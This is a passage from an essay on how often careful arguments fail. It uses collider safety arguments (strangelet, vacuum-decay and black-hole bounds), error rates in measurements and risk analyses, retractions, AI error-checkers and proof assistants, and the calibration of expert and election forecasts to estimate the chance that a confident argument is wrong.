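4. A strangelet would destroy its star in something like a supernova. A galaxy of 25 billion stars would then have about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p such explosions a year.
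5. A typical galaxy has at most about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were adding half as many again. So p must be below 10⁻¹⁹.

Multiplying this limit by the number of collisions gives a risk of less than two in a billion per year.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the full argument. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is

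1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰ ≈ 0.3%

or 1.5 million times the bound. Even so, the chance of a flaw adds more risk than the bound allows only if the fallback probability is above about seven in ten million.

Many possible errors would also have a limited effect on the bound. If the supernova rate were wrong by a factor of ten, the bound would change by the same factor. The bound is more sensitive to the speed below which a strangelet survives a collision, which Dar and colleagues put at a tenth of the speed of light. If the true value were a hundredth, the bound would rise a thousandfold, to two in a million.

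A false assumption about strangelets could remove the bound. Kent (2000) played devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* and found several ways this could happen. For example, if strangelets decayed after between a millionth of a second and a million years, those made in space would vanish before a star could form around them, but those made at RHIC could last long enough to destroy the Earth. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues accept in Brookhaven's official assessment, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, that the bound "evaporates" in such a case.

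Kent concludes that people can trust a bound only as much as they can trust every assumption behind it. This is slightly too strict because, as Jaffe and colleagues point out, losing the bound does not make strangelets any more likely. Their own case rested mainly on theory. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough, those lumps to carry negative charge, and a collision to be able to make them. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these unlikely.

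Physicists also misjudged what their results meant. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but a risk of two in a billion per year adds up to one expected disaster over that period. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". A risk that large would mean 600,000 expected deaths among the six billion people then alive. The reviewers withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. Kent's own paper misstated one of their bounds by a factor of two, an error he corrected in 2015.

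### Evidence that only survivors can see

Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, identified another flaw. Even if planet-destroying disasters were common, everyone would live on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare.

This matters most for vacuum decay. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions had already occurred in the region of space and time that could have affected the Earth. RHIC would add only 2 × 10¹¹, so they put the chance of its causing vacuum decay at less than 2 × 10⁻³⁶. But if one of the earlier collisions had caused vacuum decay, nobody would be here to observe it. The problem is smaller for black holes and strangelets, because astronomers can see that other planets and very old stars have survived.

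Tegmark and Bostrom replaced the earlier argument with one based on the Earth's age. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay often destroyed regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. From estimates of when habitable planets formed, they calculated that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years. Combined with the Brookhaven review's estimate that natural collisions would cause disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, this put the annual risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹². Over RHIC's planned ten years, the new bound was more than 10²⁴ times as high as the old one.

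Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, replied that the correction contained "a fundamental error". A black hole or an asteroid can destroy a planet only once the planet exists. Planets that formed early and planets that formed late therefore have the same chance of lasting, say, five billion years, so the Earth's late formation cannot be used to infer how often such disasters happen. The objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which could ruin a region of space even before its planets formed.

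Kent also noted that, on the Brookhaven review's most cautious assumptions, the factor of 1,000 falls to ten, which would raise the bound to 10⁻¹⁰. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit of one catastrophe in a billion years holds at only 99.9% confidence, which is too weak to support a risk estimate as low as one in a trillion.

### Three arguments about black holes

The Brookhaven review had dismissed black holes because gravity between particles is far too weak to form them. Theorists then proposed that space might have extra dimensions, in which gravity could be much stronger at very short distances. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory had undermined the reviewer Frank Wilczek's assumptions about why accelerators could not make black holes. This case is a better example of doubtful theory than Kelvin's calculation, although the extra dimensions are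 themselves speculative.

*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) answered the new concern with three arguments, each designed to hold if the previous one failed.

The most direct argument that colliders are safe is that a microscopic black hole would evaporate through Hawking radiation in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Physicists have derived this result in several ways, but no experiment has detected the radiation directly.

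Suppose, then, that black holes do not evaporate. Most would carry an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would slow down and stop inside the Earth, where they would have had billions of years to do damage. LHC black holes could therefore be a new danger only if they lost their charge. The process that would remove the charge depends on much the same physics as Hawking radiation, so a black hole that could not evaporate would probably stay charged.

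Finally, suppose black holes are both stable and neutral. How fast they grow depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining life to consume the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would have stopped inside extremely dense stars, namely white dwarfs and neutron stars, and destroyed them. But astronomers observe such stars more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so every distance falls within at least one of them, even though Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

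The chance that all three arguments fail is

P(evaporation fails) × P(charge fails | evaporation fails) × P(stars fail | both fail)

With illustrative values of one in 1,000, one in ten and one in 100, the product is one in a million. If a failure of Hawking's theory meant that physicists understood gravity so poorly that the other two arguments each had only an even chance of holding, the product would be one in 4,000.

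The arguments are better protected against this than most. The shared physics helps the charge argument, because whatever stops evaporation would probably also stop a black hole from losing its charge. The argument about stars relies on how gravity behaves at much larger distances, where experiments have tested it well. Ellis and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their review, but it is not an independent check, because it uses Giddings and Mangano's calculations and Mangano co-wrote both papers.

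### How small the fallback would have to be

Ord and colleagues asked what a reader would have to believe for the LHC to be worth the risk. If l is the largest acceptable number of expected deaths, then

6.5 × 10⁹ × P(X|¬A) × P(¬A) ≤ l

They took l as 1,000 and P(¬A) as one in 10,000, which they considered generous. The fallback probability must then be below 0.15%, or about one in 650. They thought claiming a value that low without a substantive argument would be overly bold. The limit changes a great deal with l and P(¬A).

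| Acceptable expected deaths | Flaw: 1 in 1,000 | Flaw: 1 in 10,000 | Flaw: 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 650 | about 1 in 7 |
| 10 | 1 in 650,000 | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 650 |

The row for ten deaths is closer to ordinary attitudes. Kent guessed that most people would refuse to approve RHIC if it were certain to kill more than ten or so, and thought it clear that a certainty of 120 deaths would have stopped it. Dar and colleagues' bound allows 120 expected deaths over ten years.

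Physicists could give substantive reasons for a low fallback. A flaw in the calculation about supernovae, for example, would leave all four conditions for a strangelet disaster as unlikely as before. If each condition independently had a one-in-ten chance, the fallback would be one in 10,000, which passes Ord and colleagues' test. But if the theoretical case against strangelets is already part of the safety argument, using it to justify a low fallback counts the same reasons twice, because ¬A includes the possibility that this case is wrong. The test shows which beliefs the decision depends on, but does not by itself show that the LHC was too dangerous to run.

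Kent derived a much stricter standard from British rules on nuclear waste, which set a limit of about one in a million per year for accidents that might kill around five people. Scaling this to the world's population gives a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and counting future generations lowers it to about 10⁻²². If a safety argument has a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, meeting even the looser limit requires that the yearly chance of disaster, given a flaw, be no more than one in a billion. Some officials preferred to compare the risk from colliders with the risk from asteroids, which have perhaps a one-in-a-billion chance each year of causing human extinction. Kent objected that an unavoidable natural risk does not justify adding an avoidable one.

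### Pencils and safe operation

One objection to standards this strict is that they would forbid even dropping a pencil. The risks of acting and not acting balance for a pencil but need not for a collider, although leaving a collider switched off could also do harm. Kent accepts that collider research might lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and that the chance of this need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. The research might also lead to a harmful discovery. At probabilities this low, guesses about distant consequences can outweigh the risk that the safety report addresses. The objection therefore has some force against the strictest limits, but much less when the risk is one in a million, because a speculative benefit would have to be far more likely to make up for it.

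Since then, the LHC has run for years without harm, which is good evidence against a large annual risk but almost none against a small one. Suppose someone had thought there was a 10% chance that the machine had a one-in-ten risk of disaster each year, and a 90% chance that it was safe. After 15 uneventful years, that 10% should fall to about 2%. If the feared risk had been one in 1,000 a year, the 10% would hardly change. Tegmark and Bostrom's point weakens the evidence further, because nobody would have survived a disaster to record it.

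The particles that colliders produce are more informative. Ellis and colleagues report that RHIC's measurements fit a simple model in which higher-energy collisions are less likely to make strangelets, which suggests that the LHC would make fewer than RHIC, if it made any. The measurements could have contradicted this model without a disaster that left no one to observe the result. Kent thought Brookhaven could have gathered more evidence of this kind by testing the new physics in cautious stages before running the full experiment.

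## How often careful measurements, analyses and papers are wrong

Nobody can check a collider safety argument against a long run of similar experiments, but scientists often check ordinary results by measuring a quantity again with better instruments, giving one problem to several teams, or searching published papers for mistakes. These checks come closest to measuring P(¬A), the chance that a careful piece of reasoning is flawed, although most measure something slightly different.

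### Measurements checked by later ones

Physicists report a measurement with a standard error, their estimate of how far it typically misses the true value. If errors follow a bell curve, about 5% of results miss by more than two standard errors, and about six in ten million miss by more than five.

In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old published values with later ones. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% fell outside a 98% confidence interval, when only 2% should have. In seven other sets, each with 14 to 40 estimates, the share outside ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

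Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, measured the size of the misses by taking the difference between the earliest and most recent measurements of each quantity and dividing it by the earlier standard error. In 1961, for example, the accepted mass of the electron was 0.510976 MeV, with a standard error of 0.000007. The 1990 value was 0.510999, or 3.3 standard errors higher. If errors followed a bell curve, a miss that large would happen about once in 1,000 measurements.

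He had 340 such pairs from nuclear and particle physics. Between 15% and 30% of the old values were off by more than two standard errors, and about 5% were off by more than four, where a normal distribution would predict six in 100,000. He found a similar pattern in some 200 pairs of uranium measurements from the soil around a former defence plant in Ohio. Lawyers had asked for the repeat measurements there to show that the data were credible for a lawsuit.

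Shlyakhter's explanation is that scientists misjudge their errors by differing amounts. If they all understated them by the same factor, the misses would still follow a bell curve, only a wider one. When the factor varies, a few badly overconfident measurements produce most of the large misses, and the chance of a miss falls roughly exponentially with its size. For misses of three or more standard errors, he gives the approximation

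P(miss larger than x standard errors) ≈ e^(−x ÷ (0.7u + 0.6))

Here u describes how widely the true errors vary relative to the stated ones. A value of about 1 fits physical measurements. With that value, the probability of a miss of more than five standard errors is e^(−3.85), or about 2.1%, which is some 37,000 times the probability under a bell curve.

He turned this into a rule for widening stated uncertainties. An analyst compares old estimates from a similar field with later results, finds the value of u that fits, and uses it to widen new intervals. When u is 1, a 95% interval grows from 1.96 standard errors on each side to 3.8, and a 99.9% interval grows from 3.3 to about 9. Claims of near-certainty therefore need the largest correction.

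For population and energy projections, Shlyakhter found that u was about 3, which widens the 95% interval to roughly eight standard errors. This value is less certain because forecasters usually publish low and high scenarios instead of standard errors, and he had to assume that the scenarios were meant to cover 68% of outcomes.

Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, also dropped physical measurements that missed by more than ten standard errors, to exclude outright blunders. He left out 47 of the 182 energy projections made in 1983 for 1990 too, because they missed by more than 100 standard errors. Some of those misses may look so large only because the low and high scenarios nearly coincided. Still, the rule corrects only for ordinary overconfidence, so a reader has to add the chance of a blunder separately.

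Stated errors don't seem to become more reliable with experience. The same chapter follows measurements of the neutron's lifetime, which moved closer to the modern value over the years. But physicists reduced their stated errors about as fast as their real ones, so their results were still just as many standard errors off.

### Heavier tails in a larger sample

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, examined about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from physics, medicine and comparisons between laboratories. He compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity, so he did not need to know the true values. If one team reports 80 ± 3 and another 100 ± 4, the combined uncertainty is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the results differ by 20 ÷ 5 = 4 standard errors.

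| Type of measurement | Pairs more than five standard errors apart | Multiple of the bell curve's rate | Standard errors needed to cover 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 12% | 210,000 | 9.0 |
| Fundamental constants | 7.8% | 140,000 | 7.2 |
| Nuclear physics | 3.3% | 58,000 | 4.0 |
| Particle physics | 2.4% | 42,000 | 3.7 |
| Medical research | 2.0% | 35,000 | 3.5 |
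| Stable particles only | 0.7% | 12,000 | 2.5 |
| Bell curve | 0.000057% | 1 | 1.96 |

A five-sigma disagreement is therefore almost never due to chance. In particle physics, chance accounts for about one in 42,000, and the rest occur because at least one team got something wrong or left something out.

The rates also fall more slowly than Shlyakhter's formula predicts. In particle physics, 0.4% of pairs disagree by more than ten standard errors, while the formula predicts about 0.05%. Bailey points out that the earlier studies that found exponential tails had all excluded some data. Bukhvostov had already noticed in *On the probability distribution of the experimental results* (1997) that the exponential pattern in particle data holds only up to about three standard errors. At six standard errors, deviations were about ten million times as common as a bell curve predicts.

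Old, crude experiments don't explain these errors, because the comparisons between laboratories have the heaviest tails of all and most were less than 16 years old. Publication bias can't explain much either. Laboratories in those comparisons did not know the expected answer, and if errors followed a bell curve, journals would have to reject millions of studies for each false five-sigma result they printed. Measurements of the fundamental constants were unreliable despite the constants' importance, though the set contains only seven quantities, and much of the trouble comes from Newton's gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure.

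The causes that people did find were varied. Physicists at CERN's earlier collider found that stray currents from local trains were disturbing its magnets. A ring that held samples in place at the US standards laboratory had slipped slowly over 35 years and spoiled several measurements of radioactive half-lives. In 1996 a German team published a value for the gravitational constant that was 50 standard errors from the accepted one, and took eight years to trace the error to a plausible assumption about one component. A shift of 6.5 standard errors in another constant came from a mistake in a long theoretical calculation. Most of these are failures of the model, in the earlier division into theory, model and calculation.

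Bailey suggests that teams catch large errors by repeating a measurement under different conditions, but that these repeats amount to only a few independent checks because they share people, equipment and methods. Physics results published around the same time also agree better than results published far apart, which suggests that teams share methods or expectations. Teams that share a mistake will agree with each other, so error rates are probably higher than the table implies.

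Six national laboratories measuring physical standards such as length and mass had the best record in the study. They share methods and compare results regularly. Bailey estimates that about 0.1% of such results would still be off by more than five standard errors, a thousand times the rate under a bell curve. When the same laboratories analysed chemical samples, such as mercury in salmon, their errors had tails as heavy as those of most other results in the study.

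### One chemical plant and seven teams

Risk analysts seldom have a better measurement to check their estimates against, but they can compare their estimates with one another's. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes ASSURANCE, a project in which seven teams from six European countries assessed the same ammonia storage plant between 1998 and 2001. The teams included consultants, research institutes and Britain's safety regulator. They received the same documents, visited the site, questioned its staff and agreed on some assumptions. Six of the teams then calculated how often particular accidents would happen.

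| Accident | Lowest estimate, per year | Highest estimate, per year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in a 4-inch pipe | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 12 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 26 |
| Rupture of the refrigerated tank | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 |
| Break in a 10-inch pipe | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 |
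| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 |

Across the 11 accidents that the teams had in common, the median ratio between their estimates was about 150. When two estimates differ by that much, at least one must be wrong by a factor of 12 or more. For the truck unloading arm, at least one team was wrong by a factor of about 160.

The teams' estimates differed mostly for mundane reasons. One team assumed the 10-inch pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was always in use. Teams sometimes took different failure rates from the same reference source. They agreed best on the 4-inch pipe, but they had assumed lengths for it of anywhere from 5 to 1,500 metres, so even that agreement was partly a coincidence.

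They also disagreed about the effects of an accident, most of all where the science was unsettled. For a burst pressurised tank in light wind, estimates of how far away the gas could kill someone ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. For a ruptured ship's tank spilling liquid ammonia onto water, the estimates ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute the wider range to poor knowledge of how such spills behave.

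The teams' calculations implied that an accident with a frequency of one in 100,000 per year would affect from 20 to 2,000 people, depending on the team. Without the most pessimistic team, the upper figure falls to 200. The project used an invented population, denser than the real one, so these figures show how much the teams disagreed but not how much danger people living near the plant faced.

The teams agreed much better on which accidents were more likely. All six put the catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank at or near the bottom of their lists. An assumption that raises every estimate by the same factor doesn't change their order, which is a good reason to trust a risk analyst's ranking more than the absolute figures.

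A reader who saw only one team's report would have had little warning of how much the teams disagreed. Lauridsen and colleagues describe an earlier European exercise in which each team gave an error range for its own estimate, and these ranges were much narrower than the spread between teams. In both exercises the spread is only a minimum for the error, because teams working from the same documents can make the same mistake.

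### Retractions, slips and spreadsheets

Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate how often academic papers contain a major flaw. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about six in every 100,000 papers. But readers examine papers in leading journals much more closely, and a statistical model suggested that 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received that much attention. Ord and colleagues use a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw in their main example. This is at the bottom of the range, and they call it rather optimistic.

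They treat the range as a lower bound. A journal retracts a paper only if somebody notices a serious flaw and the editors act. Many wrong papers are never retracted because researchers just stop relying on them. Only 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest mistakes, and counting those alone would lower the range to between 0.06% and 0.6%. But a reader deciding whether to trust a paper has no reason to exclude fraud.

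Small mistakes are far more common. Emili García-Berthou and Carles Alcaraz checked statistical results in samples of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* and found that about 11% of the results were wrong, mostly because of rounding or copying errors. At least one such error appeared in 38% of the *Nature* papers and 25% of the *British Medical Journal* papers.

Drug doses in hospitals provide an error rate for very simple sums. Studies of drug charts find errors in about 5% of administrations, and 15% to 40% of these errors concern the dose. So the dose is wrong 1% to 2% of the time, even though staff know that a wrong dose can kill. Ord and colleagues' rate of one error per 1,000 simple calculations therefore assumes that risk analysts, who have more time to check, are at least ten times as reliable as hospital staff.

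Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use find errors in about 88% of them. Even a low error rate per formula can produce a figure this high. If a spreadsheet has 200 formulas and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is an 87% chance of at least one error. Many of those errors will be harmless. But one mistake in a data-processing program reversed the handedness of several protein structures, and scientists had to retract five prominent papers that relied on the program.

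### Searching papers with AI

AI systems can search far more papers for errors than people could check by hand. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and a leading AI journal, TMLR. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and sums, and a second tried to remove false alarms.

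The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one mistake in 99% of papers. More than half of the reported mistakes were in the mathematics. To test the checker, the researchers examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates hold for the whole sample, the true average is about 4.7 × 0.83 ÷ 0.6, or 6.5 mistakes per paper.

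The share of papers with a "potentially substantive" mistake is more useful, and it was 24% at ICLR, 31% at NeurIPS and 36% at TMLR. It still does not measure how often arguments fail, because it includes mistakes that would only confuse a reader as well as ones that could change a result. For example, one paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs of examples when it was about 0.3 million. This counted as substantive, although the experiment may have been sound. Another paper's proof contained an invalid step, which is closer to the kind of mistake that matters here. Bianchi and colleagues do not report how many papers had a false main conclusion.

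Even these numbers would mean little without the human check. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that three other models flagged most of the published articles they were given as containing "clear errors". The share of articles flagged depended much more on the model than on the journal. The researchers looked at some of these claims and found that a few were plausible, others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point, and others were wrong.

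AI checkers also miss many errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to insert 713 errors into peer-reviewed papers, each meant to invalidate a key claim. GPT-5, the best system tested, identified 39% of them, even with ten guesses per paper. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models on 145 verified errors. The better one found 14% to 18% when asked for an ordinary review and 25% when told to verify the paper. It caught about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims but at most 36% of the places where numbers contradicted each other.

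Newer models probably do better, but at these rates a clean report is weak evidence. Suppose a paper has a 10% chance of containing a fatal error, and a checker finds 39% of such errors and raises no false alarms. If it finds nothing, the chance of a fatal error falls only to

(0.1 × 0.61) ÷ (0.1 × 0.61 + 0.9) ≈ 6.3%

A second run of the same checker would help less than this formula suggests, because it would tend to miss the same errors.

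### What a proof checker can and cannot catch

Mathematicians can check their work much more strictly by writing a proof in a formal language and having a program such as Lean confirm that every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. Ordinary proofs skip steps that look obvious, and some of these turn out to be wrong. Sébastien Gouëzel found a gap in a published geometry proof while writing it out for a proof checker called Isabelle. He and the original author, Vladimir Shchur, repaired the proof, and the main theorem still held. The published argument was flawed even though its conclusion was true, which is probably common in mathematics because people often have several reasons to believe a theorem before anyone proves it.

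On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Machine checking removes nearly all the doubt about the reasoning behind a result like this. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the one people meant to prove, though there is also a very small chance of a fault in the checker. People can look for such a mismatch in a short list of definitions, which they can examine far more thoroughly than a long proof.

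An argument about the world can rest on false assumptions even if every calculation in it has been checked. A program can confirm that if a reactor's pumps fail independently at a certain rate, its risk is below one in a million, but it can't confirm that the pumps do fail that way. The analyst in the earlier example was about 93% sure of the whole argument, and most of the doubt was about the model. Checking the calculations perfectly would raise that confidence only to about 94%. A proof checker might have caught the slip behind the 6.5-sigma error, but it would have passed Kelvin's calculation of the age of the Earth, because his mathematics followed correctly from the assumption of a solid planet.

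### Failure rates for informal arguments

None of these audits examined informal arguments, which go from premises to a conclusion in words, perhaps with a few estimates. A reader who needs a starting figure for P(¬A) therefore has to take one from audits of other kinds of work.

The retraction estimate has an upper end of 1% and counts only flaws that people noticed and acted on, which suggests that a 1% chance of failure is too low for most arguments. Rates of serious disagreement between measurements are mostly between 1% and 12%. Across the three AI outlets, about 27% of papers had a potentially substantive mistake. If one in five of those mistakes undermined the paper's main conclusion, which is a guess, about 5% of papers would fail. On this evidence, 5% to 10% seems a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a careful argument is wrong after other people have examined it. If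 the fallback probability is 50%, a 5% chance of failure keeps the overall probability between 2.5% and 97.5%, however extreme the argument's own figure.

This may be too pessimistic. A measurement can be off by many standard errors and still be accurate enough for almost any purpose. The 1961 value for the electron's mass was off by 3.3 standard errors but by less than 0.005%, and nobody would call an argument that used it a failure. A short argument also has fewer places for a mistake than a paper with dozens of formulas and an appendix. If its conclusion depends only on a rough estimate, even a fairly large error may not change it.

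Other differences suggest a higher error rate for abstract arguments. Bailey included only quantities that scientists had measured at least five times, so the teams knew that somebody might check their work. Many abstract arguments are never checked this way. An error in a formula is also easier to spot than a word that changes meaning between two steps, and GPT-5 found planted errors in mathematics more often than errors in text. Arguments about unprecedented events are more like the analyses of the ammonia spill on water, where competent teams differed by a factor of 150, than like measurements of an electron's mass. That is a reason to start above 10% for an argument about a mechanism nobody has observed, but the audits give no basis for choosing between 15% and 50%.

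## The record of confident forecasts

Forecasters mostly argue in words, from a theory or a few precedents to a prediction about an election or a war, and a few years later everyone can see whether they were right. Their record therefore covers the informal arguments that audits of measurements and papers leave out. The share of "certain" events that fail to happen gives the overall probability directly, as the hypoxic pilots' success rate does, so it differs slightly from P(¬A) and needs no fallback added.

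### How forecasts are scored

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses the two standard scores, the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better, and forecasters do best on both by stating what they believe.

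| Stated probability | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 99.9999% | almost 0 | almost 1 | almost 0 | 13.8 |

The Brier score hardly distinguishes 99% from 99.9999%, so a good average score is little evidence that someone's claims of near-certainty should be believed. The log score does distinguish them, and it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens. Tetlock and colleagues avoided infinite scores by counting every 0% as 1% and every 100% as 99%.

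A calibration curve groups forecasts by their stated probability and plots how often the events in each group happened, which shows where the errors are. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on a diagonal line. An overconfident forecaster's curve is flatter. For example, 75% of the events given a 90% probability might happen, and 25% of those given 10%. Calibration is only part of skill. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and forecasts 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

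Checking calibration near 0% or 100% takes a lot of data. A forecaster would need about 3,000 independent forecasts of 99.9%, all correct, to show with 95% confidence that such forecasts fail no more than once in 1,000 times.

### Political experts who were sure

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political scientists, economists, journalists and other experts for almost 20 years. Collins writes in *Expert Political Judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining at the next election, and that the expert divided ten points among them. Most of the experts had doctorates, and they averaged 12 years of experience.

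In all, 284 experts made 82,361 predictions. According to a review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events the experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the "sure things" did not.

The formula from the start can turn these rates into a rough value for P(¬A). Suppose a sound argument is never wrong, and the three outcomes are equally likely when the argument is flawed. A sure thing then fails with probability P(¬A) × 2/3, so a failure rate of 27% implies that P(¬A) is about 40%. An "impossible" event happens with probability P(¬A) × 1/3, so a rate of 15% implies 45%. The assumptions are crude, but the two estimates agree fairly well, and both are far above the 5% to 10% suggested earlier for careful arguments that other people have examined.

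Rounding explains only a little of the gap. With only ten points to hand out, an expert who meant 96% had to write ten out of ten, but if every "certainty" had really meant 95%, only one in twenty would have been wrong. The experts also lacked training in probability, rewards for accuracy and prompt feedback, as Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) point out in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*.

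The experts in the study did better than undergraduates, but they barely beat a rule that assigned each outcome a probability of one third, and they struggled to beat specialists from other fields. The study is famous for a joke that the experts did little better than a dart-throwing chimp, a comparison that Tetlock and colleagues say readers have often exaggerated.

Style of reasoning affected accuracy, but years of experience did not. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's division of thinkers into hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who combine many small and sometimes conflicting ideas. Foxes were better calibrated and better at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't. They also changed their minds more when events surprised them, moving about 59% as far as their own earlier odds required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. If Bayes' rule called for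 a drop from 80% to 40%, a typical fox would have stopped at about 56% and a typical hedgehog at about 72%.

An abstract argument for near-certainty is often hedgehog reasoning, since it applies one mechanism to a large question. Tetlock's result is a reason to assign such an argument a higher P(¬A), though it compares kinds of people and doesn't show that any particular theory is wrong.

### The 2016 election models

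In late October 2016 the writer Paul Campos described a consensus among elite observers that Donald Trump's chance of becoming president was "functionally zero". He was puzzled that Nate Silver's forecasting site, FiveThirtyEight, still put it at nearly one in five, and betting markets at one in ten. By election day the Huffington Post's model gave Hillary Clinton about a 98% chance of winning and the Princeton Election Consortium's gave her about 99%, while Silver's gave her about 71%.

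All three relied on much the same polls. The main difference was how far they allowed for the polls to be wrong in the same direction everywhere. Suppose a candidate loses only by losing three particular states, and has a 20% chance of losing each. If the states are independent, the chance of losing all three is

0.2³ = 0.8%

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the polls are too kind to the candidate in every state, in which case each state is lost with probability 80%. Otherwise the probability is 5%. Each state on its own still has a 20% chance of going the wrong way, but the chance of losing all three becomes

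(0.2 × 0.8³) + (0.8 × 0.05³) ≈ 10%

or about 13 times as much. Clinton lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, each by less than one percentage point.

Shared errors like this have ordinary causes. Before the vote, the statistician Andrew Gelman noted on his blog that about 60% of Americans vote in a presidential election but fewer than 10% answer a pollster. Bad news for a candidate can make the candidate's supporters less willing to respond, which moves every poll at once even if nobody has changed their vote.

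One election can't prove that 71% was the right figure. A commenter on the same blog noted that fewer than ten presidential elections have had comparable polling, which is too few for a proper calibration curve. Still, Trump's victory was about 14 times as likely under a 29% forecast as under a 2% forecast, so a reader who had trusted the two models equally should have shifted strongly towards Silver's.

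A general discount, assuming a 5% chance that the argument fails and a 50% fallback estimate, would have lowered the 98% forecast only to about 96%. Readers who wanted to reach 71% had to find the specific fault, which was treating polling errors as more independent than they are. Silver had made a similar mistake earlier, when he used a six-stage calculation to dismiss Trump's chance of winning the nomination.

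### Forecasters who need little correction

Later evidence suggests that not all confident forecasters are as badly calibrated as Tetlock's experts, so readers can't shrink every confident forecast by a standard amount. Moore and colleagues analysed three years of data from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies' research arm between 2011 and 2015. The data included 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. Overconfidence averaged about 3%, most of it in the most confident forecasts, and was 1% among people who had both training and teammates.

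The training took about an hour and halved overconfidence over the following year. It taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several opinions, use statistical models where they could, and watch for both overconfidence and excess caution. These forecasters had therefore discounted their first impressions before they wrote down a number, and a reader who discounts the number again may make it less accurate. For example, if events that a group gives a 95% probability happen 94% of the time, the group's error is one percentage point. A reader who assumes a 10% chance that the group's reasoning fails, and a 50% probability for the event in that case, would lower 95% to 90.5% and increase the error to three and a half points.

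The project called its most accurate participants superforecasters. Tetlock said in a class (Edge, 2015) that they were open-minded in much the way foxes are, and tried to make fine distinctions between probabilities. AI systems have since caught up with them on at least one test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists 17 entries that rank above superforecasters on its preliminary table.

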